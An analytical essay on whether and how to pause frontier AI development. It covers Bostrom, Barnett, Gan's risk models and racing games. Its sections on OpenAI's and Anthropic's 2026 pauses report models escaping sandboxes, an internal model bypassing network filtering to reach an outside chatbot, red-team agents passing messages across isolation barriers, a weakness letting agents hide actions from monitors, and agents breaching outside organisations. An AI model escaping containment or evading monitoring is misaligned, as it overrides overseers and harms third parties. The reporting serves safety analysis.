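In a later version of the model, Bostrom separates the time until AGI is available from any pause before people deploy it. He expects moderate safety progress in the first period, since researchers don't yet have the system itself. Once they have it, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

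He expects progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for around another year. He then expects it to slow to its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow. The best pause after AGI becomes available is therefore often a few months or a few years. If developers can run tests that indicate how dangerous the system is, they do better to base the length of the pause on the results than to fix it in advance.

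Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It resembles the plan Grace had heard, to get close and then stop, but Byrnes's objection to hurrying on the way doesn't apply to it. For Bostrom, the main benefit of arriving earlier is that fewer people die of other causes first. In some of his scenarios, hurrying to AGI is worthwhile because it lets researchers have the productive pause without making everyone wait too long. This argument is about the harm from delay, and it also depends on developers actually pausing.

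### Who counts?

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity survives, it could spread through space and last for a very long time. Extinction would remove that entire future, whereas a delay would only postpone it. If that future lasted a billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 1% of it, or ten million years of delay. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should put safety far ahead of speed.

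The two papers are consistent because the later one considers only the interests of people who already exist, which Bostrom calls the person-affecting perspective. He left the other perspective for future work and wrote in a preface to the forum version that finding the best date overall would require considering more than his paper covers.

Even people alive today don't all have the same interest in haste. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier date. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to make the best launch date earlier.

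In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström rejects Bostrom's exercise and objects that it leaves out future generations, including living people's concern for them. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. At the very least, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

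A footnote in Bostrom's paper strengthens this objection. He lets the probability of disaster represent the expected share of people who die. The simplest version of his model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of humanity. Many people who would consider a desperate gamble on everyone's behalf would refuse to kill most of the world so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

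Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers might take literally.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Matthew Barnett says he favours faster AI largely because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. He gives little weight to how the pace of AI development would affect the world over billions of years, because he thinks nobody can predict those effects.

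Barnett also argues that "Astronomical Waste" doesn't apply to AI in the way people assume. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave no intelligent life to spread through space, but an AI that did so would presumably survive and could build its own civilisation. He agrees that human extinction would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but he thinks it should be weighed against the lives AI could save, without treating the trillions of possible future people as decisive. Some critics reply that the AI civilisation might contain no conscious beings, in which case nearly everything of value would be lost. Barnett sees no reason why a computer couldn't support minds that matter morally.

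His position allows for some delay. He would accept a year's wait that reduced the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's wait that reduced it by one. At current death rates, the year would mean about 62 million deaths and save 800 million lives in expectation, while the decade would mean about 620 million deaths and save 80 million. (Barnett puts the deaths over a decade at nearly a billion.) He objects to the longer wait because of these deaths, though it too would lower the chance of extinction.

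Barnett believes that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them. Like Huang's comparison with cars, this argument depends on people still being able to learn from the accidents. A commenter on Barnett's essay agreed that society learns from using a technology but said that adapting is harder when change is very fast.

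Another commenter suggested speeding up useful tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down the language models that worry people. Barnett thinks specialised tools would do much less for human health than general AI agents, because medical progress depends on whole industries. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, he says, since these also needed large plants to liquefy helium. He believes the general abilities that make AI agents useful also make them dangerous. If he is right, differential development can't deliver most of the benefits he wants. It could still reduce the harm from a delay, since patients would not have to wait for cures that specialised tools help to find.

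### Ways in which a pause could raise the risk

Bostrom also lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might go wrong. A pause that exempted national security could move AI work into the military, where he expects less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and leave people unwilling to accept a later, more useful one. Enforcement could require a powerful system of control and make totalitarian government more likely. Work could also move to less scrupulous developers, or an overhang could build up.

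Bostrom calls these outcomes plausible but does not estimate their likelihood. Most of them depend on how a government designs the pause. For example, an international agreement with inspections could leave out a military exemption, although Bostrom thinks tight global enforcement would increase the risk of the pause becoming permanent. He prefers that a leading developer use some of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. In early 2026, he thought any such lead was only a few months long.

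Any pause prolongs the dangers of AI systems already in use and of everything else that more advanced AI might have helped prevent. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make new biological weapons, help start a major war or disrupt politics. If so, a long pause just before AGI would be more dangerous than an equally long one now. But he also expects researchers to learn the most at that stage. A pause lowers the total risk only while it reduces the danger of the next step by more than the danger that builds up in the meantime.

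## How much safety does an extra month buy?

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates how much a pause gains through safety research and how much danger builds up while it lasts. Most of the numbers are judgments, but his model shows which ones matter most. It is also useful background for the slowdowns of 2026, which lasted days or weeks rather than the years some researchers want.

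### Turning safety research into risk

As in Gan's model of agreements between countries, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts, and chips double every six months. A leading company gives half of its chips to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to its customers. Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, and the danger in any month is

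hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the state hazard of current AI, *k* is the step hazard of each unit of added capability, and the pace is how much capability the company adds per month. Both *h* and *k* rise as AI becomes more capable. In a pause the pace is zero, so only *h* remains. Each 0.69 added to safety knowledge, *S*, halves both kinds of danger.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan defines catastrophe as people irreversibly losing control of AI. He starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which corresponds to *H* = 1.386.

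Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the start, keeps 5% of its chips on safety research, and adds no chips during the pause. Each month of research removes 8.3% of the remaining later hazard. After 12 months, 35.6% of that hazard is left, so it falls from 1.386 to 0.493. The AI that exists during the pause adds only 0.018, because early systems are not very dangerous. The total hazard is about 0.511, which gives a 40% probability of catastrophe. The pause therefore lowers the probability by 35 percentage points, or about three points a month.

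The 40% is a number Gan put into the model, not a result of it. The AI Futures Project had judged, in a worked example, that full speed carries a 75% risk, and that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that arrangement as a 12-month pause and then chose the monthly yield that produces 40%. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The calculation only shows what yield follows from accepting both probabilities and treating the arrangement as a year's pause.

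The next table shows how much the result depends on that yield. The last column of the lower three rows applies the same formula to other values.

| What a month of safety research removes | Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month early pause |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% of later hazard | 75% | 40% |
| 4.2%, with the full-speed risk kept at 75% | 75% | 57% |
| 4.2%, with AI as dangerous in itself as in the first row | 93.5% | 81% |
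| Nothing, with the full-speed risk kept at 75% | 75% | 76% |

With half the yield, about 60% of the later hazard remains after the year, so the cumulative hazard is 0.849 and the pause lowers the risk by 18 percentage points instead of 35. That calculation holds the full-speed risk at 75%. But a company that never pauses also relies on safety research, so weaker research makes full speed more dangerous too. In the third row, which allows for this, the pause lowers the risk by only about 13 points, and the remaining risk is higher than the first row's risk without a pause.

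The value of an extra month also depends on the starting probability. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. If full speed carries a 10% risk and the pause cuts the cumulative hazard in the same proportion, the risk falls to about 3.8%, or by roughly half a percentage point per month. With eight billion people alive, each month would save an expected 40 million lives, compared with the five million or so people who die of all causes in a month. So even on the lower estimates of risk, an early month would be very valuable, and it would still be worthwhile if the reduction in risk were several times smaller.

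### When waiting stops helping

Gan also gives a condition for whether a short pause lowers the risk. Let *m* be the safety knowledge that the company gains per month of waiting, *A* the cumulative hazard still ahead of it, and *w* the monthly hazard of the AI it already has. Waiting lowers the risk if

*m* × *A* > *w*.

The left side is the later danger that a month of research removes. The right side is the danger the company adds by keeping its present AI unimproved for another month. The following values come from his formulas, again for a company that keeps 5% of its chips on safety and adds no chips during the pause.

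| Pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month of research | Added by a month of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.08 | About 0 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

At month 15.9, two thirds of the danger is still to come, so research still has much to protect against. Waiting stops helping because the AI that exists by then is about 35 times as dangerous to keep as the one at the start. Pausing a month later makes things worse, although the company may by then have much better evidence that something is wrong.

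There is little time in which a halt would help because AI speeds up its own development in this scenario. Capability rises slowly for a year, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs. A regulator who waits for clear signs of danger before calling a halt might have only weeks left in which it would help.

How long pausing stays worthwhile also depends on what the company does with its chips during the pause. If it moves the chips from capability research to safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, and a month's pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.255 instead of 0.117. Pausing is then worthwhile until month 16.7. If the company uses all its chips to serve customers, it learns half as fast as usual, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

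Gan compares several rules that each cause a year of delay with one that causes none, this time assuming continued growth in chips. Without any rule, the risk is 75%.

| Rule | Fall in risk at the fitted yield | Fall in risk at half that yield |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee large shares of the chips to customers and safety, and leave capability research the rest | 58.6 points | 34.7 points |
| Halt capability research for a year and give its chips to safety | 54.8 points | 35.0 points |
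| Halt both kinds of research and give all the chips to customers | 12.3 points | 8.2 points |
| Make capability researchers work with older models | 6.8 points | Risk rises by 6.4 points |
| Take chips from customers for safety, with no delay | 29.1 points | 14.9 points |

In this model, a company that moves some of the chips that serve its customers to safety research, without delaying anything, lowers the risk by more than twice as much as one that stops all research for a year. Most of the benefit of a delay comes from the research done in the extra time.

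The rule about older models does badly because it slows the company most when AI is improving fastest, which is also when the AI it already has is most dangerous. But if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, with its yield tripling over the period, the same rule lowers the risk by 18.9 points.

An early pause can also reduce risk when nobody learns anything during it. In Gan's scenario, chips pile up during a 12-month pause at the start, so the company passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster passage removes 0.201, which takes the risk from 75% to about 70%. People usually cite this build-up of chips, called a computing overhang, as a reason against pausing. Here it slightly lowers the risk, but only because Gan assumes that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. If hurried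 steps are more dangerous, the overhang could raise the risk instead. Even under Gan's assumption, a year-long pause without learning raises the risk if it starts at month 12.8 or later.

### Learning first and catching up later

Governments may want to promise both that the danger will never exceed some monthly limit and that no stage of development will come more than a year late, since a rival could use a longer delay to overtake them. Gan asks how productive safety research has to be before anyone can keep both promises.

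He sets the limit at 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the last and most capable AI in his scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. At the fitted yield, a company that gave every chip to safety research would need 2.9 months per halving, or 17.2 months in all. It has 30 months, counting the 18 months of full-speed development and the permitted year. Since 17.2 divided by 30 is 0.57, no rule can satisfy both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value.

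That bound is generous, because a company that gave every chip to safety research for 30 months would never build the AI. Gan's practical plan, which he calls learn-then-replay, runs as follows:

1. For 12 months the company stops capability research and gives every chip to safety research.
2. It then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed, exactly a year late. Its stock of chips has quadrupled in the meantime, so it needs an eighth of them for capability research instead of half.
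3. It gives all the remaining chips to safety research until the final AI is finished.

This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. It needs more than the minimum of 0.57 mainly because the last steps are themselves dangerous. At the end, step hazard is as large as state hazard, so researchers have to halve the total hazard once more. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan hasn't found a plan that works or proved that none exists.

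Learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and a 2% risk at the fitted value. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If a regulator could be sure that productivity was no lower than the fitted value, a version in which the company learns for 7.5 months would keep both promises. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

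Learn-then-replay depends on lessons from early models still protecting people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, the plan needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so it fails in the scenario it was built for. Slowing down whenever the danger reaches the limit can also increase the total risk, because a modest danger lasts for so long. At half the fitted yield, with the full-speed risk kept at 75%, a company that does this falls 25 months behind and the total risk rises to about 82%.

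### What OpenAI did with its pauses

No company has done anything like learn-then-replay. OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, each time because its models had got out.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It wrote that it then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume, and that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August it also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to harden its research environments, attack them in search of weaknesses, and expand its monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed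 on hold for longer, while OpenAI used smaller runs to gather more evidence about how the model behaved. Besides the break-in, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that Astra might reach the level of cyber capability it classes as critical, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported.

Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes how a model soon got past the hardened environments. On 20 September, an internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to consult an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically but didn't, and OpenAI stopped it only about two and a half hours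 later.

So at least one way out remained after the August pause. The alarm worked, which is some improvement on the weeks before July, when OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. But these were different incidents, and nobody can say whether the monitoring would have caught this one without the August work.

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, with source code and hints from its researchers. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured OpenAI services, and used them to escape, move between systems, reach the live internet and pass messages across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI reported these results in a statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security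 concerns*, and said they had led to patches and tighter network restrictions. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on, so the repair also helped people outside OpenAI.

This is the clearest safety gain from any of the year's slowdowns, because each repair closes a route that an agent used in a test. OpenAI could have run the same tests without stopping, but its most capable models would then have been training in environments that still had the holes. The exercise also gives people who favour speed an argument, since capable AI agents did much of the searching and needed less than two weeks.

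The gain, however, is in containment, which protects people from a model that would misbehave but doesn't make the model less likely to try. OpenAI considers its protections sufficient for training to resume but, as Exame noted, admits that future models may find other gaps. Knowledge about containment becomes less useful as models improve, and Gan's plan won't work if too much of the safety knowledge gained is of this kind.

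Outside checks have been limited so far. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

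### Anthropic's summer pause and winter delay

After Anthropic breached outside organisations during its own tests, it said in a post at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and transferred some staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted companies to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to him to be missing. He also wanted outsiders to be able to predict and verify the pace of development, instead of companies deciding case by case to slow down.

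By late October, Anthropic had gone further and postponed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to improve the quality of its alignment. No incident had forced the decision. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers stopping altogether neither feasible nor desirable.

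WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that took 12 weeks a year earlier would take about six. So even if all work at Anthropic had stopped during the six-week delay, the delay would only have restored the time that a year of acceleration had cut from one 12-week stretch.

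Not everything stopped, as the sceptical blogger at Tech Trenches pointed out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. The blogger also found the delay listed among the risks to investors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock market debut. A company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so the blogger believes that something really was postponed. But nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and outsiders won't see when training starts. Anthropic had earlier held back its model Mythos for much longer, from February to June, but that delayed a release rather than the start of training.

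Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, but it alone decides what counts as satisfactory. Mowshowitz sees the same problem with Amodei's broader promise to stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely, since Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out. When Amodei announced the delay at the end of November, most of it was still ahead, so Anthropic had no results from it to show. A claim of progress in January would be more convincing if the company published what it had repaired, as OpenAI did in October, and let outsiders test the repairs.

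### How much time do these measures gain?

The AI Futures Project has modeled how much such measures delay more capable AI. Lifland reports that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the company's other research continues, so the delayed run can use any better methods researchers find in the meantime.

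By this estimate, Anthropic's other measure, the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research, would have a larger effect. If a company kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. He also stresses that each figure is the middle of a very wide range.

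Combining these estimates with Gan's formula gives a rough sense of scale. The last column shows the risk if the whole delay were an early pause at the fitted yield.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% |
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 74.8% |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks | 73.6% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | 2 months | 69% |
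| Full pause for a year | 12 months | 40% |

The column probably overstates how much the waiting periods improve safety. They delay the second milestone by more than the first, so part of the extra time comes late, when the existing AI is dangerous to keep. Under Gan's assumptions, a late month adds less safety than an early one, or even reduces it.

Anthropic, however, postponed its run by six weeks so that its security would be ready before the new model existed. If thieves would otherwise have copied the weights, the postponement could prevent a great deal of harm without delaying any capability, so calendar time is the wrong measure of its value. The same is true of alignment methods that have to be in place when training begins. The estimate of two or three days covers only the delay in danger and leaves out anything that Anthropic's staff achieve by January. Lifland also sees some value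 in rehearsal, since a company that has tried a 14-day wait will know more about how to run a 90-day one.

None of this comes near the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires. He would like a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

### Slowing down in order to go faster

In the arguments so far, speed is something a company gives up for safety. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that pacing helps AI development go faster, which he sums up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The idea is that accidents also stop work, usually at a worse moment than a planned pause would.

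OpenAI's year partly supports this. The company lost 25 days to two halts in reinforcement learning, on top of the longer hold on its largest run and the weeks engineers spent rebuilding research environments. If a three-day check in early September had found the gap in the address filtering, the company would have avoided an 11-day pause and saved eight days overall. Such a check saves time on average if it lowers the chance of an 11-day pause by more than 3/11, or about 27 percentage points.

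This gives a company a selfish reason for caution that people can accept without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Even Huang could accept it, since he thinks a company that is losing control of its development should pause.

But it justifies only the caution that saves the company time. Hugging Face staff had to deal with an intrusion that OpenAI's agents caused, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times reported. Those losses don't appear in a count of OpenAI's lost training days. Two-week stoppages also couldn't persuade a company to spend a year on safety research first, as Gan proposes. A company might accept a longer pause if it expected, before any accident, that one would lead to a government ban. The calculation also assumes that after an accident someone can still stop the work, repair the fault and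 start again.

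## Is the world safer if a careful developer moves faster than its rivals?

A company that pauses alone for safety work may fall behind a less careful rival. Some people conclude that careful developers have to move fast. They argue that somebody will build powerful AI soon whatever any one company does, so safety depends on who gets there first. In their view, a careful developer in the lead can take its time over the most dangerous steps, while one in third place has little influence over what the leader does. They therefore think careful developers should build up a lead now and use it for safety work later.

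### A lead depends on two dates

The argument is about a developer's speed relative to its rivals, but a company usually gains a lead by developing AI faster, and its rivals can respond by speeding up too.

Suppose a careful company would reach a dangerous capability in month 30 and a reckless rival would reach it in month 33. The company then has 30 months for ordinary safety research, followed by three in which it alone can study the dangerous system. Now suppose the company hurries and arrives a year sooner.

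| Invented case | Careful company arrives | Rival arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurries | Month 30 | Month 33 | 3 months |
| The company hurries and the rival doesn't respond | Month 18 | Month 33 | 15 months |
| The rival speeds up by half as much | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months |
| The rival speeds up by just as much | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |

A careful developer that hurries never delays its rival. At best, it replaces months without the dangerous system with months in which it can study that system in the laboratory before the rival has one. Suppose that for each month the developer gains, its rival gains a fraction *q* of a month, and that the developer learns *v* times as much about safety in a month with the system as in a month without it. Hurrying then adds to safety knowledge only if *v*(1 − *q*) is greater than 1. This requires *v* to be above 2 when *q*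 is 0.5, and above 10 when *q* is 0.9. Even then, the developer must spend its whole lead on safety instead of building more capable systems.

A leader's success shows rivals what is possible and helps them raise money, and they can also learn directly from its models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the ministry is right that the practice is common, followers everywhere gain from the leader's progress.

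Several companies can also each believe they are the careful one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If three of them follow the argument from leadership, all three speed up and may end up with the same leads as before but less time.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams that can trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the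 enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, and both know this. If *e* is 1, B gains nothing by letting A win, so it would drop all its precautions to get ahead, which would bring its score to 1.2. To stay in front, A must limit its safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%.

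If *e* is 0.5, B is less desperate. When A's safety is 0.6, losing is worth an expected 0.3 to B, because A has a 60% chance of success and B values that success at 0.5. B therefore won't lower its own safety below 0.3 to win. At that level, both scores are 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The model partly supports the argument from leadership. With *e* at 1, doubling A's lead to 0.6 lowers the risk from 70% to 40%. But if B's capability rises by the same amount as A's, the risk doesn't change. The model also gives both teams the same values. A takes precautions because it is comfortably ahead, and B would do the same with the same lead. The model doesn't include when powerful AI arrives, so it leaves out the harm of reaching it sooner.

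Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The next table shows the results of their formulas with a maximum of 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
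| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how their capabilities compare, because cutting safety then gains them little. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by half that amount, since capabilities range up to 2. Winning instead of losing gains it *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases it would have won anyway, which are half of all cases when two teams are equal. With *e* at 1, the gain from cutting safety never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose total safety. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to cut safety.

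There are exceptions. If capability matters less, with a maximum of 1, and *e* is 0.5, the risk is lower when two teams know each other's capability (42%) than when each knows only its own (56%). Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly. When the maximum is 4, *e* is still 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

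Only the winner's precautions matter in this model, so the loser can do no harm. But real developers who fall behind still train and run powerful systems. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a two-player race led players to make unsafe choices. The game had simple rules, but the result suggests that a careful developer who pulls ahead may make its rival more reckless.

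### Private prizes and shared danger

Gan asks in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* how fast companies go when they compete for commercial leadership but share the danger. In his scenario, which his other papers also use, full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies those odds by 2.5.

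He calculates a hurdle, which is how much cumulative hazard a month of delay has to remove before a company accepts it. For *N* identical companies, it is

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Under a rule that binds every company, the hurdle is only *r*, because companies that slow down together keep the same odds.

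A company that slows down alone bears the whole loss from waiting but shares the added protection with its rivals, which turns *r* into *Nr* in the formula. It also gives up some of its chance at the prize, which the second term measures. With three companies, *r* at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.0825, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. So the racing companies turn down a month's delay even if it would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points.

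| Case | Computing power for capability research | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule for three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

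In this model, one company can lower the risk by slowing down alone. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06% while the other two remain free to choose, they reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. But by Gan's formulas, the company then finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%.

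Extra safety research also achieves less in a race. If all companies raise the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they respond to the lower danger by putting the other 75% into capability research. The risk falls to 54%, whereas it would fall to 4% if they did the same safety research under a common rule.

These results don't prove that competition makes companies hurry. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce this. He can conclude only that impatience and shared danger couldn't explain such haste by themselves if the risk is as high as 75%. If the risk is 25%, the racing hurdle is about seven times the common one instead of 33 times. The contest then accounts for less than half of the difference in risk between racing and coordination, averaged over the two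 orders in which he removes the causes. The companies in his model are also identical, so he doesn't test whether a careful one should lead.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every company published its capability findings immediately, the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing how capable a rival is tends to increase the danger. Sharing the methods that made the rival capable has a different effect because it removes the lead that the teams are competing for. Gan cautions that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

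### The race to the top

Amodei rejects the simplest argument for a careful developer taking the lead. He wrote in November 2026 that his "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks recruits who say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

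Amodei acknowledges that a company in second place can influence how others behave, but he thinks the leader has more influence. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore accepts some extra speed in return for more influence. Nobody has measured the added speed or the added influence, and Amodei's evidence for the influence is his own account of recruitment.

Mowshowitz describes this as running a race to superintelligence and a race to the top at the same time, and drawing others into both. He considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't make up for the extra speed. Someone who thought those standards were nearly sufficient could conclude the opposite from the same facts.

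Amodei still argues for keeping a lead when he writes about countries. He opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In his September essay, he wanted coordinated pacing that would preserve the American lead, and he called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such limits help the leader gain a lead by slowing the rival, without requiring the leader to go faster, so they avoid the problem in the earlier table, at least if the rival can't find a way around them.

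### Washington and Beijing

But chip restrictions can make cooperation harder. China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally wonder what cooperation on safety looks like while the United States restricts its access to computing power. *Racing to the Precipice* models the leader's safety as depending on the ratio of its lead to the enmity between competitors, and chip restrictions may increase both.

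China objected to a slowdown on terms that would keep it behind, but it did not dismiss the danger of AI. The head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, the Los Angeles Times reported.

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he wants to keep the American lead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, and he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Later that month, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said that the United States was "leading by a lot" and that a leader doesn't open its technology to the other side. In the argument from leadership, a long lead makes it possible to slow down, but Trump treats it as a reason to keep going, so even a very long American lead would add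 no safety under his policy.

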